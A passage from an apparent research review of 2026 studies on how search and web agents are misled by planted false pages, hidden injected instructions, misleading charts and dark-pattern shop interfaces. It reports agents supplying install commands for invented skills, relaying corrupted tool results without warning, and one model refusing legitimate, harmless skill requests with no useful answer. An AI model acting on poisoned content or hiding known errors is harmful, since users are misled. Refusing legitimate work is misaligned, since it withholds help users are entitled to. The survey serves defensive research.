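Two further studies placed false pages among real search results. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, planted pages promoting invented products and services and counted how often models recommended them. When three planted pages agreed, Gemini-3-Flash recommended the product in 77.3% of cases when those pages were at the top of the results, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. With only about 44 cases in each position, a true difference of ten points could easily go undetected. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, found that GPT-4.1-mini did slightly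 worse when the unreliable page came first. It failed 90.5% of the time even with the page in last place, so moving the page up could raise the failure rate by at most 9.5 points.

These effects were most likely small because the agents received most of the list whatever its order. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the text of five pages at once, and DeerFlow passes the documents it retrieves to the part of the system that writes the report. Shah and Ozgur's agents saw only titles, snippets and site names, and had to decide what to open. If an agent opens the first article and stops, as GPT-4o did with the fine, rank determines what it reads. Rank might therefore matter in *Synthetic Web* even though it hardly mattered elsewhere. The rank tests also cover only false pages that made it onto a short list of results, and a page on the fifth screen may never reach the agent. Zhu and colleagues'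 documents had to be relevant enough to make the list, and the researchers varied the position only of those that did. The other three studies guaranteed the false page a place.

A second reason may be the kind of falsehood. Four other articles contradicted the $8.7 million fine, but few web pages are likely to state that a chemistry program lacks a feature nobody has ever proposed. There is therefore little to contradict a false document about such a feature, wherever it appears in the list.

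Timing had a much larger effect than rank. Zhu and colleagues found adoption rates of 40.5% when false documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they appeared during later searches, and 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. In this last condition, the documents were at the very bottom of the final results list, which is further evidence that rank mattered less. An agent that sees a false document early has the rest of the task to find better evidence, or to drop the document as it condenses its notes. Dong and colleagues also found that a page introduced in the third round of searching did more harm than one introduced in the first.

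The studies disagree about whether more false documents do more harm. Chen and colleagues found that planting three different sources instead of one raised Gemini-3-Flash's rate of bad recommendations from 39% to 77%, while repeating a single source made no difference. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, extra documents barely affected open-source agents, but Gemini Deep Research went from 27% with one document to 54% with three. Both sharp rises occurred in Google systems, so sensitivity to extra documents may be a trait of those models. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten shopping agents on a corpus of 72,039 clean pages and found that they were worse at recognising bad evidence when the planted pages seemed to corroborate each other.

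### False facts do more than hidden orders

Chen and colleagues hid text in web pages where a human visitor wouldn't see it. The text was either an order to the agent to recommend a product, which is prompt injection, or a false claim in the product's favour. Gemini-3-Flash recommended the product in 2.3% of cases with the order and 18.2% with the false claim. The page and the hiding places were the same, so the difference must come from the wording. Most of the other models ignored both kinds of hidden text, but visible planted pages led to more recommendations. Across all 13 models, a fake authority led to a recommendation in 14.2% of cases, three agreeing sources in 24.8%, and a chain of sources citing one another in 37.2%.

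Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern with 300 test questions and 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude-Sonnet-4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and several sizes of Qwen3. They measured the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the planted page produced the intended harmful answer. For the five models they ran as deep research agents, the average was 10.5% for prompt injection and 57.1% for misinformation, so agents that resist instructions planted in web pages can evidently still accept false claims from them.

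Models differed widely in how often they recommended the planted products. In Chen and colleagues' main test, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 recommended none in 264 cases and GPT-5.4-mini recommended two, while Gemini-3-Flash recommended 83. A model can score zero and still be influenced by the planted pages, so Chen and colleagues also graded how far each answer had moved towards the attacker's aim. In 8 of Claude-Sonnet-4.6's 264 cases, the answer moved noticeably in that direction without recommending the product. All of these models are older than the best models of late 2026.

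GPT-5 did far better here than in the invented worlds. When it could choose its own searches, Dong and colleagues' misinformation pages succeeded against it in only 8.3% of trials. This may be partly because their unreliable page appeared last among real results, and probably also because GPT-5 already knew something about the subjects. Shah and Ozgur deliberately ruled out such prior knowledge, so their test better isolates how an agent weighs sources but is less useful for estimating how often it goes wrong on familiar subjects.

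### From a recommendation to an install command

GPT-5.4-mini seems to have been protected in the same way. It averaged only 1.36 searches per case, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models relied on what they already knew. The researchers then tried a subject on which there was less to know, "skills" for the open-source assistant OpenClaw. A skill is an add-on that gives an agent a new ability, such as booking travel or running payroll. The researchers asked Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend one, and in the misleading runs, three planted sources praised a skill that didn't exist.

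| | Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended a planted product in the main test | 0 of 264 | 2 of 264 |
| Gave the install command for the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gave no useful answer when the search was clean | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its skills when the search was clean | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The two models had almost the same results in the main test but opposite results here. The newer GPT-5.5 also gave the command in all ten cases. In a wider comparison of 18 cases across OpenClaw and two other agent systems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 invented skills, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 accepted none.

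Claude-Sonnet-4.6 was safe, but it was no help to a user with an honest question. Its refusals depended partly on what the skill would do. Chen and colleagues changed four of the requests so that the skill would only read information, for example listing flight prices instead of booking a flight. The model then stopped dismissing OpenClaw as fake or unsafe, but it still gave no useful answer in three of the four cases.

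The samples are small, and neither model installed anything. An install command in an answer is about as close to an action as this design gets, because a user or an agent with a terminal could run it. Even so, checking for install commands was enough to overturn the impression of GPT-5.4-mini from the main test.

### When every planted document is true

Accurate documents can also mislead an agent. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted documents that were accurate but answered a slightly different question from the user's. For instance, if the user asks which film officially won Best Picture, the planted document correctly names the film that was first announced by mistake. Zhang and colleagues use the term "lazy grounding" for when an agent takes the answer without checking which question it answers. A fact-checking filter does not catch these documents because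 they contain nothing false.

They ran three models (Tongyi DeepResearch, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) on four benchmarks, with 100 questions from each. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest fall was 17.3 points, for Tongyi DeepResearch on the search benchmark xbench, where it gave the neighbouring question's answer 27.0% of the time. Accuracy rose in one combination, from 43.0% to 52.3% for Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp+, apparently because the model sometimes used the neighbouring answer as a clue.

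Zhang and colleagues report directed failures separately. On BrowseComp+, Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy fell by 7.7 points, from 27.0% to 19.3%, but it gave the planted answer in 36.3% of runs. In most of those runs, the agent must have replaced one wrong answer with another, since it had few right answers to lose. A drop in accuracy can therefore badly understate how much planted material controls an agent that was already often wrong.

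Some of the difference between models came from which documents they opened. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 xbench runs for each model, and snippets from the planted documents appeared in all of them. Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one planted document in 74 of these runs, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 2. Gemini 3 Flash gave the neighbouring answer in 7.7% of its runs on that benchmark. This low rate may be due as much to how rarely it opened the planted documents as to its judgement.

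They also tried telling GPT-5 mini to keep the original question in view and to state what each piece of evidence supported before using it. This reduced its use of the neighbouring answer from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy with the planted documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%. It seems that avoiding that answer often did not lead the agent to the right one.

### Right answers reached by unsound routes

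An agent can also answer correctly without acknowledging that the evidence it was given was false. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 ICML paper, starts from runs in which agents had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the run continue with unaltered tools. They altered 3,175 runs across three models. Of the runs they judged, 87.5% still ended with the correct answer, but 54.8% did so without the agent ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, which is about five in eight recoveries. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in 71% to 78%. The models often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice when it was fluent and wrong.

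This high recovery rate came under much easier conditions than Shah and Ozgur's collapse, so the two results may not conflict. Every run began as one the agent could complete, only one output was false, and the models may have already known many of the answers. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) covers the harder case, in which the tool keeps returning misleading evidence. It also adds a third run in which the agent receives no evidence from its tools. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, did worse with persistently misleading evidence than with none.

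A silent recovery is hard to interpret because the agent may have noticed the error and not mentioned it, or a later search may have happened to supply the right fact. In the second case, the same agent will fail when no later search supplies the right fact. Either way, the user doesn't learn that one of the sources is bad. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), by contrast, some agents questioned a corrupted result and even mentioned the correct value, but still gave the user the corrupted one without a warning. None of the 14 models in that study consistently resisted corrupted results from all three tools tested (web search, a code runner and a second language model).

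Bi and colleagues found a similar gap between how agents handled evidence and what they finally answered. Letting their shopping agents run their own searches made the final answers more resistant to planted pages but did not make the agents better at recognising bad evidence. Telling the agents to be careful made them check more, but the checking rarely led them back to a good answer. Dong and colleagues provide some evidence that scrutiny does help. They read summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning in 842 trials and found that the planted page succeeded in 15% of the trials in which the model had discussed whether its sources were credible, and in 35% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the model may discuss credibility more when the planted page is less convincing.

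### Whether anyone acts on the answer, and at what cost

A false report does harm only when somebody relies on it, and none of these studies measured whether anyone did. The closest evidence is mixed and comes from language models asked to judge the answers as a reader might. Dong and colleagues' judge rated answers about as helpful with an unreliable page present as without one (92.2 against 91.4 out of 100, for agents that chose their own searches), which suggests that a user would see little reason for caution. Chen and colleagues' judge gave answers that recommended the planted product a credibility of 0.39 out of 1, against 0.79 for answers that didn't, so a careful reader might hesitate to trust them. Asking the agent to check its own answers is a poor substitute for such a reader. On consumer technology questions, models gave their own compromised answers an average of 0.61, while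 the outside judge gave them 0.30.

Like a count of wrong actions, these scores leave out the size of each loss, so a chemist wasting an afternoon counts the same as a company setting aside $6.2 million too much for a fine.

Even with the costs known, an adoption rate wouldn't be enough to predict the harm from an agent that acts for itself. Let *r* be the share of false conclusions the agent adopts, *a* the chance that it acts on one it has adopted, and *b* the chance that it acts on one it has rejected. The share of false conclusions that lead to a wrong action is

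*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

Studies that score answers measure only *r*. Suppose one agent adopts 30% of false conclusions, always acts on those, and never acts on the rest. It takes 30 wrong actions per 100 false conclusions. A second agent adopts 5% and always acts on those, but it also acts on 39% of the conclusions it rejects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct acted at that rate on payment and credential notices it had rated as untrustworthy. The second agent takes 42 wrong actions per 100, but a test that scored answers would rank it as much safer than the first.

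## Changing only the evidence and scoring the action

The corpus studies score a written answer, but researchers can also compare an agent's actions across paired runs. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) did this with charts in *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*.

### Two versions of one dashboard

Li and colleagues started their benchmark, MisVisAgentBench, with 508 misleading charts, most of them from two earlier collections for testing whether models can read such charts. They kept a chart only if it had a recoverable correct reading, an identifiable trick and a plausible link to a decision. A language model helped screen the charts and people checked its choices, leaving 243. The team built office tasks around these, such as choosing which region gets priority or deciding whether a case needs escalating. Two postdoctoral researchers and two PhD students reviewed the charts, tasks and web pages,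 and 140 tasks passed. For each task, the team made a clean chart by removing the misleading design and keeping everything else the same.

In 34 of the 140 pairs, a label or callout on the misleading chart contradicts the plotted values or has no support in them. In 26, the chart shows only cherry-picked data, and in 19 an axis is reversed. Others distort a scale or overlay two different scales. One task asks the agent to find the largest source of urban water and send it for extra review. The misleading chart gives groundwater the tallest bar but labels it 29.8%, while surface water has a shorter bar labeled 41.2%.

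The agent reads an overview page, opens the dashboard, goes to a form, picks an option from a menu and submits it. The menu contains the right action, the misled action that the chart's trick suggests, and an irrelevant action that is valid but doesn't settle the question. The agent can't see the scoring labels. If it sends groundwater for review, it has taken the misled action, and the result counts as a directed failure.

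Li and colleagues tested 13 models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5; OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4; Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Flash; and the open models Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Qwen 3.5 Plus. Several of these were released in 2026, so the results are more current than most in this field, though newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since superseded them.

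### Counting failures in pairs

For a given model and task *i*, let *C*ᵢ be 1 if the agent succeeds with the clean chart and 0 if it doesn't, and let *M*ᵢ be the same for the misleading chart. Let *L*ᵢ be 1 if the agent takes the misled action in the misleading run. Over *N* tasks, the main measures are

paired robust accuracy = Σ *C*ᵢ*M*ᵢ / *N*,

conditional failure rate = Σ *C*ᵢ(1 − *M*ᵢ) / Σ *C*ᵢ,

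conditional directed-failure rate = Σ *C*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / Σ *C*ᵢ.

Paired robust accuracy is the share of tasks the agent gets right with both the clean chart and the misleading one. The two conditional rates exclude tasks the agent fails with the clean chart, since the misleading chart can't have caused those failures. The 13 models and 140 tasks give 1,820 combinations of model and task.

| | Right with misleading chart | Wrong with misleading chart | Total |
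|---|---|---|---|
| **Right with clean chart** | 720 | 689 | 1,409 |
| **Wrong with clean chart** | 67 | 344 | 411 |
| **Total** | 787 | 1,033 | 1,820 |

Success fell from 77.4% (1,409 of 1,820) to 43.2% (787). Paired robust accuracy was 39.6%, and the conditional failure rate was 48.9% (689 of 1,409). In 616 of those failures, the agent took the misled action. It took the irrelevant action in 25 and ran out of steps in 48. The conditional directed-failure rate was 43.7% (616 of 1,409).

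Of the 641 wrong choices that agents submitted on these tasks, 616 (96%) were the one the misleading chart pointed to. This is much more informative than a fall in accuracy would be, because agents that were merely confused should have spread their wrong choices over both wrong options. However, 50% is too low a benchmark, because the irrelevant action may be easy to rule out. A better benchmark would be how often agents that erred with a clean chart picked the same wrong option, but Li and colleagues break down the failures only for the misleading runs.

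### Tasks that agents solved only when misled

The 67 tasks in the bottom left cell look odd, because a misleading chart shouldn't help. Most of them are probably due to chance, since an agent given the same task twice doesn't always do the same thing, and the agent did each of these tasks only once with each chart. In a few, the clean chart may have been harder to read.

This kind of chance variation inflates the conditional failure rate. Suppose an agent gets a task right 80% of the time whichever chart it sees, so the misleading chart has no effect. The agent will still succeed with the clean chart and fail with the misleading one in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of pairs, and the reverse will happen equally often. A researcher who kept only the pairs where the agent succeeded with the clean chart would find that it failed with the misleading chart in 20% of them, and would wrongly attribute those failures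 to the chart.

The overall fall in success doesn't have this problem, because luck affects the clean and misleading totals alike. That fall is 1,409 − 787 = 622 tasks (also 689 − 67), or 44.1% of the clean successes. This is not far below 48.9%, so noise makes little difference to the pooled result, though it matters more when comparing models.

| Model | Right, clean | Right, misleading | Right both times | Conditional failure rate | Overall fall as a share of clean successes |
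|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 40.3% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 51.4% | 49.3% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.1% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 36.4% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 76.4% | 28.6% | 27.9% | 63.6% | 62.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.7% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 43.5% | 25.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks slightly more fragile than Claude Opus 4.8 on the conditional rate but much less fragile on the overall fall. Haiku failed 55 tasks with clean charts but solved 15 of those with misleading ones, which suggests that many of its results with clean charts, both successes and failures, were luck. Opus 4.7 solved no task with misleading charts that it had failed with clean ones, so its two figures agree.

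Repeating the clean runs would show how often agents fail by chance. If an agent solves a task with a clean chart and then fails it with the same clean chart, the trick can't be the cause, so the rate of such failures could be compared with the conditional failure rate. A side experiment by Li and colleagues gives a rough estimate. They ran GPT-5.4 inside CUGA, an open-source agent framework, both with and without a written procedure for checking charts. On the clean pages, it solved 112 tasks without the procedure and failed 6 of those (5.4%) with it. If the procedure made little difference to clean tasks, about one success in twenty disappears by chance. That is far too few to explain GPT-5.4's conditional failure rate of 55.4% in the main test. Haiku's results presumably vary more between runs.

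### Warnings, checklists and hesitation

The written procedure told the agent to inspect axes, units and labels, and to follow the numbers when they didn't match the shapes. It helped very little. On misleading pages, GPT-5.4's successes rose from 57 to 60 out of 140, as 20 tasks went from wrong to right and 17 went from right to wrong.

McNemar's test uses only the 37 tasks that changed. If the procedure had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. Thirty-seven tosses split 20 to 17 or more unevenly about 74% of the time (*p* = 0.74), so this result is no evidence that the procedure worked. It doesn't show that the procedure was useless either, since a test on so few tasks could easily miss a modest benefit.

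Li and colleagues also gave six commercial models a general warning that the dashboard might contain a misleading chart. Average success with misleading charts rose from 40.8% to 45.6%, still far below the same models' 76.4% with clean charts. GPT-5.5 improved a lot, while several others barely changed or got worse. Li and colleagues added the warning only to the misleading runs, so they couldn't see whether it also made agents distrust honest charts. That would be a drawback, because agents might then refuse genuine requests.

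A user might hope that a misled agent would at least hesitate. Li and colleagues measured extra steps as the number of browser actions in the misleading run minus the number in the clean run. They also gave each run a hesitation score,

*b* + *u* + 2*v* + 3*h*,

where *b* is the number of steps beyond the shorter run of the pair, *u* counts repeated selections of the same option, *v* counts switches between options, and *h* is 1 if the agent ran out of steps while deciding. The weights of 2 and 3 are a judgement about how much each sign matters.

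On average, misleading charts added 0.20 steps and 0.78 points of hesitation. Li and colleagues correctly interpret this as the charts making agents slower and less certain, but the averages come from a small minority of runs. Only 94 of the 1,820 pairs had two or more extra steps, and 195 had a hesitation score at least two points higher. Most misled agents went to the wrong option about as quickly as they would have gone to the right one, so monitoring for hesitation would miss nearly all of them.

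### Whether a menu choice is more than an answer

One could object that MisVisAgentBench is just a chart quiz, since picking "groundwater" from a menu in a web form is very close to answering "groundwater" when asked which source is largest. A large potential gain can make it sensible to act on an unlikely claim, but this task has no stakes that might make an agent's action differ from its answer. Li and colleagues also didn't ask a separate copy of the agent the question directly, so their results can't show whether any agent would have answered correctly and then submitted the wrong form.

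One trace suggests this could happen. On the water task, Claude Opus 4.7 remarked that the labels didn't match the bar heights and wrote that it would trust the numbers. It then selected groundwater, commenting that this bar was the tallest. For that one step, it acted against the belief it had stated. It next listed both percentages, switched to surface water and submitted that. Li and colleagues chose this trace because the model recovered, so it isn't evidence of how common such slips are. They also treat the model's comments as output that accompanied its actions, not as a view of its reasoning.

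Still, the benchmark does well on the checks needed to support a claim about belief. The request, the menu and the rules are the same in both runs, and the action changes in the direction the evidence suggests. A false belief about the chart is the obvious explanation for most of the 616 directed failures, but false belief isn't the obvious explanation for failures on many of the deceptive web pages that other researchers have tested.

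### Deceptive interfaces

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into doing something they didn't intend, such as a warranty box that a shop has already ticked. Four benchmarks test whether agents fall for these designs while doing ordinary tasks.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) contains 600 generated tasks on artificial websites and saved copies of 100 real pages with dark patterns. Each generated task has a control version without the pattern. Agents completed at least 98.7% of the control tasks and never ended up with the unwanted outcome, so the patterns must have caused the failures in the other versions. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to insert 123 dark patterns into 55 live shopping, travel and media sites as the pages loaded. Of 29 human participants, 25 thought the sites' owners had put the patterns there.

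In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) built TrickyArena, a testbed with a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, and 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off. They used it to compare six agent programs running on the same model. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) wrote WebDecept, a plug-in that adds seven kinds of deception to a simulated shop. They followed the agent through 45 purchases from browsing to checkout.

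| Study | Models | How often the pattern worked on agents | On people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues, generated tasks | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 | 60–79% | 31% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, a GPT-4o-based model | 32–38% | 33% |
| Ersoy and colleagues, one pattern at a time | GPT-4o in six agent programs | 12–72%, average 41% | not tested |
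| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0–100%, depending on pattern and prompt | not tested |

All these models are at least a generation behind the best models of late 2026. The rates in the table also measure different things, because each team chose its own patterns and its own definition of falling for one. In the two studies that included people, people fell for the patterns at about the same rate, but the agents' rate was twice as high in one study as in the other. GPT-5 fell for 71% of the patterns in Cuvin and colleagues' study and 32% of those in Guo and colleagues' study, which used a different agent program.

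### False beliefs, missed details and extra work

A dark pattern can mislead an agent about a fact, for example with a made-up message about how many people have bought something. It can also put a fact where the agent is unlikely to look, or make the right action take more work than the wrong one. Only the first kind gives the agent false evidence, as the misleading charts do.

Fake popularity is the clearest case, and the two studies with human participants got very different results for it. In Cuvin and colleagues' tests, it worked on agents 60% to 94% of the time and on people 18% of the time. In Guo and colleagues' tests, both agents and people avoided it more than 90% of the time. The most likely reason is that the claim was relevant to the agent's task in Cuvin and colleagues' tests but not in Guo and colleagues'. In Guo and colleagues' example, the message appears beside an offer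 of a free trial, which an agent that came to the site for something else can decline without deciding whether the message is true. Cuvin and colleagues' tasks include buying the best air fryer, where the agent has to choose between products and popularity is some evidence of quality. An agent can ignore false evidence about something irrelevant to its task, just as it can ignore a planted order, without doing the task any worse.

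The air fryer task shows a belief forming in response to a pop-up that urged the visitor to buy one fryer before it disappeared. With a small reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different fryer. With a large budget, it closed the pop-up but later recalled it as a possible clue that the advertised fryer was worthwhile, and bought that one. The task named no standard for "best", so the choice itself is hard to call wrong, but the pop-up seems to have been the reason for it.

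Other patterns work without the agent believing anything false. For example, an agent that buys a preselected protection plan may have no opinion about whether its user wants one. Guo and colleagues also hid a product's extra fees behind a line of text and counted a failure if the agent never clicked to read them. Agents and people together avoided this pattern only 11% of the time, compared with 29% for preselected options and 45% for confusing wording such as double negatives.

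Telling an agent what to check can show whether it had merely missed something. Shi and colleagues added unrequested items, such as a donation, to the shopping cart. When they warned agents only that websites might not be trustworthy, all five models proceeded to checkout every time they got that far. The rate fell to between 11% and 27% when they gave the agents rules, including one to check that the cart held only what the user had asked for, so the models could evidently recognise an unwanted donation once they checked for one.

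However, the rules also led GPT-5.1 to complete fewer purchases in the cart scenario, 9% compared with 53% under the general warning. It sometimes removed the extra item and carried on, but in most cases it seems to have stopped, which the rules also told it to do if the price looked wrong.

The same rules did little to stop agents from paying a total that was 20% too high. Agents still paid it 75% to 100% of the time, although the rules told them to compare the total with the sum of its parts. GPT-5.1 paid every time, but it became much more cautious when Shi and colleagues raised the total to 1.5 times and then twice the right amount. The total did affect its decisions, so it may have skipped the arithmetic unless the figure looked strange. The rate of unsafe actions doesn't measure the size of each overcharge, whereas studies of trading agents record losses in money.

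Dark patterns that add work are among the most effective. Obstruction, which includes pop-ups that get in the way and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, worked on Cuvin and colleagues' agents 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 44% for people. It also had the highest average success rate in Ersoy and colleagues' tests, at 52%. In one of their scenarios, a large button accepts all cookies, while rejecting them takes several clicks. An agent that presses the large button may know exactly what it is agreeing to, so it can act wrongly on a correct belief, like an agent that pays a doubtful invoice because it treats refusing as undesirable.

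What an agent overlooks depends partly on how its program presents the page. In Guo and colleagues' study, agents that worked from the page's code as well as a screenshot could easily find a faint close button on a pop-up, and they avoided pop-ups at least 93% of the time. Agents with only a screenshot avoided them 66% of the time. But when advertisements were disguised as ordinary buttons, the screenshot-only agents did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 running in the program that read the code, by nearly 40 points. That program drew a box around the fake button and sometimes left the small word "Advertisement" outside it. A tester could therefore make the same model look more or less gullible by changing only the program.

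### Agents that escape by failing

A weak agent may never get far enough in the task to fall for a pattern. Ersoy and colleagues recorded both whether the agent fell for the pattern and whether it finished the task.

| Agent program (all with GPT-4o) | Fell for it, finished | Fell for it, failed | Avoided it, finished | Avoided it, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 40.5% | 31.8% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
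| BrowserUse | 46.2% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 17.0% |
| DoBrowser | 29.5% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 37.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 5.7% | 25.8% | 12.9% | 55.7% |
| WebArena | 5.0% | 9.9% | 17.9% | 67.2% |
| Agent-E | 8.3% | 3.8% | 21.6% | 66.3% |

Agent-E fell for only 12.1% of the patterns and Skyvern for 72.3%, but Agent-E also failed 70% of its tasks. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 runs in which the weaker agents had avoided the pattern and failed the task. In most of them, the agent got stuck at an obstacle or gave up before reaching the point where the pattern could take effect, such as the checkout with the warranty in its cart.

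Failing to finish tasks doesn't explain the whole difference. Among the tasks each agent finished, Agent-E had fallen for the pattern in 28% and Skyvern in 72%. A weak agent probably finishes the simpler tasks, which offer fewer chances to go wrong, so even this comparison makes Agent-E look somewhat better than it is.

The same problem affects Cuvin and colleagues' most striking claim, that more capable models are easier to manipulate. When they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning allowance from 256 tokens to 16,384, the success rate of dark patterns rose from 37.6% to 71.2%, but the rate of finishing the task also rose, from 16.4% to 26.9%. With the small allowance, the two rates add up to 54.0%, so the agent neither finished the task nor fell for the pattern in at least 46% of runs. With the large allowance, it may have done neither in as few as 1.9%. If few runs did both, the pattern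 worked in about 70% of the runs where the agent did at least one with the small allowance and 73% with the large one, which is hardly a change. The smallest of the four Qwen2.5-VL models they tested, with 3 billion parameters, also did neither in at least half its runs. More reasoning may well have made agents easier to manipulate in cases like the air fryer, but these totals are weak evidence that it did so in general.

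### Shops in which every fact is true

If the score counts only good outcomes, an agent can't get credit for resisting manipulation by doing nothing. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) scored agents this way in nine simulated marketplaces. Each task has exactly one best product, which meets all the user's requirements and beats every other eligible product on each of the user's preferences. An agent that gets lost receives the same score as one that buys the wrong product.

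Each task ran in two versions of the marketplace, one neutral and one that favours a random set of other products. The catalogue, prices and product details are identical, and the agent can reach every relevant fact before it pays. Only the order, prominence and timing of the information change, and unlike a planted review, these changes add no false information. The favoured products may appear first, carry a sponsored label or a discount badge, or show part of their cost only later in the purchase.

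Across five model families and 52 tasks, each run three times, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3% in the others. GPT-5.6 Sol on its low reasoning setting, the strongest in that comparison, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. In a harder set with 2,112 products over 88 pages, the same model on its high setting fell from 90.0% to zero. In all 50 of those failures, it stopped on the first page of results and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best.

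More capable models did better here. On the general-retail tasks, high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 51.7% to 90.0%, and medium effort raised GPT-5.5 from 11.7% to 50.0%. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored at or near zero. Cuvin and colleagues reported the opposite trend, and the difference in scoring may explain much of the disagreement. An agent that gets better at using websites will fall for more dark patterns simply because it encounters more of them, but it also needs that skill to find and buy the best product.

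Li, Epperson and colleagues then switched on one mechanism at a time for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had bought the best product every time in the neutral shop. It did so 63.3% of the time with sponsored placement alone, 75.0% with unfavourable ranking and 83.3% with delayed prices. The other five mechanisms, including scarcity messages and trust badges, each lowered the rate by between 1.7 and 10.0 percentage points. Placement and ranking, which mostly determine what an agent sees first, had a much larger effect than scarcity messages and badges, which are meant to persuade it of something.

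Placement can affect more than whether an agent sees a product. In a further test, the researchers moved one inferior product from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top. In the normal position, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48. The agents may have taken the slot as a recommendation, which would be a mistaken belief about the product. Or they may have looked at the product early, found it acceptable and stopped before seeing anything better. In that case, everything they believed about it was true, but they didn't know about the alternatives.

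The results of adding structure to the agent's search suggest that stopping early was the main problem, at least in the large catalogue. The researchers gave the agent a fixed statement of the user's request and a tool to check before buying whether its search was complete and its facts were settled. With both, GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to 80.0% on the hard tasks. It reached 66.7% with the checking tool alone, 6.7% with the fixed statement alone, and 13.3% with much the same advice in the prompt. On the easier retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 11.7% to 66.7% with the structure and to 30.0% with the advice, although the advice added nearly as many steps as the structure did.

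Delayed prices, however, do produce a false belief. The search results give the true price of a product's basic configuration, but the price of the configuration the user needs appears only on the product's own page. With only delayed prices switched on, GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, always the one with the delayed price. As with true documents that answer a related question, the agent mistakes correct information, here the basic configuration's price, for the answer it needs.

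A few of the failures concern how the agent weighs its user's goals, rather than facts or attention. When a user asked for two qualities and gave them equal weight, such as a light laptop with a long battery life, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved as if the one mentioned first mattered more. It bought the inspected product that was best on the first-mentioned quality in 45 of 50 runs, and in 41 of 50 when the order was reversed. An observer who assumed that the agent had understood its user's goals would wrongly conclude that it held odd beliefs about laptops.

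In the ACES experiments, reported in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had agents choose from a page of products in a mock shop. They randomised the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels so that they could estimate the effect of each feature separately. All the models favoured the top row but differed in which column they preferred. They were less likely to choose a product with a sponsored label and more likely to choose one that the platform endorsed. If *CAVEAT*'s agents reacted to labels in the same way, the harm must have come from the sponsored slot's position, despite its label.

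A product's position on the page is a poor reason to buy it, but the ACES agents may have been reasonable to count sponsored labels against a product and endorsements in its favor. Neither experiment alone can show what the agents believed about the products. ACES shows why a tester should vary cues one at a time, because two cues that appear together on a real page can have opposite effects on the agent's choice.

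### Counting only what the agent carries out

Most of the scores so far come from a choice the agent makes at the end of a task. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter rule to a wider range of harms, including cancelled orders, altered orders, distorted reviews and leaked addresses. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent takes an action that achieves the attacker's aim. If an agent reads a planted review and recommends cancelling an order but doesn't cancel it, the attack has failed. The studies of planted product pages counted recommendations as successes because they could observe nothing further.

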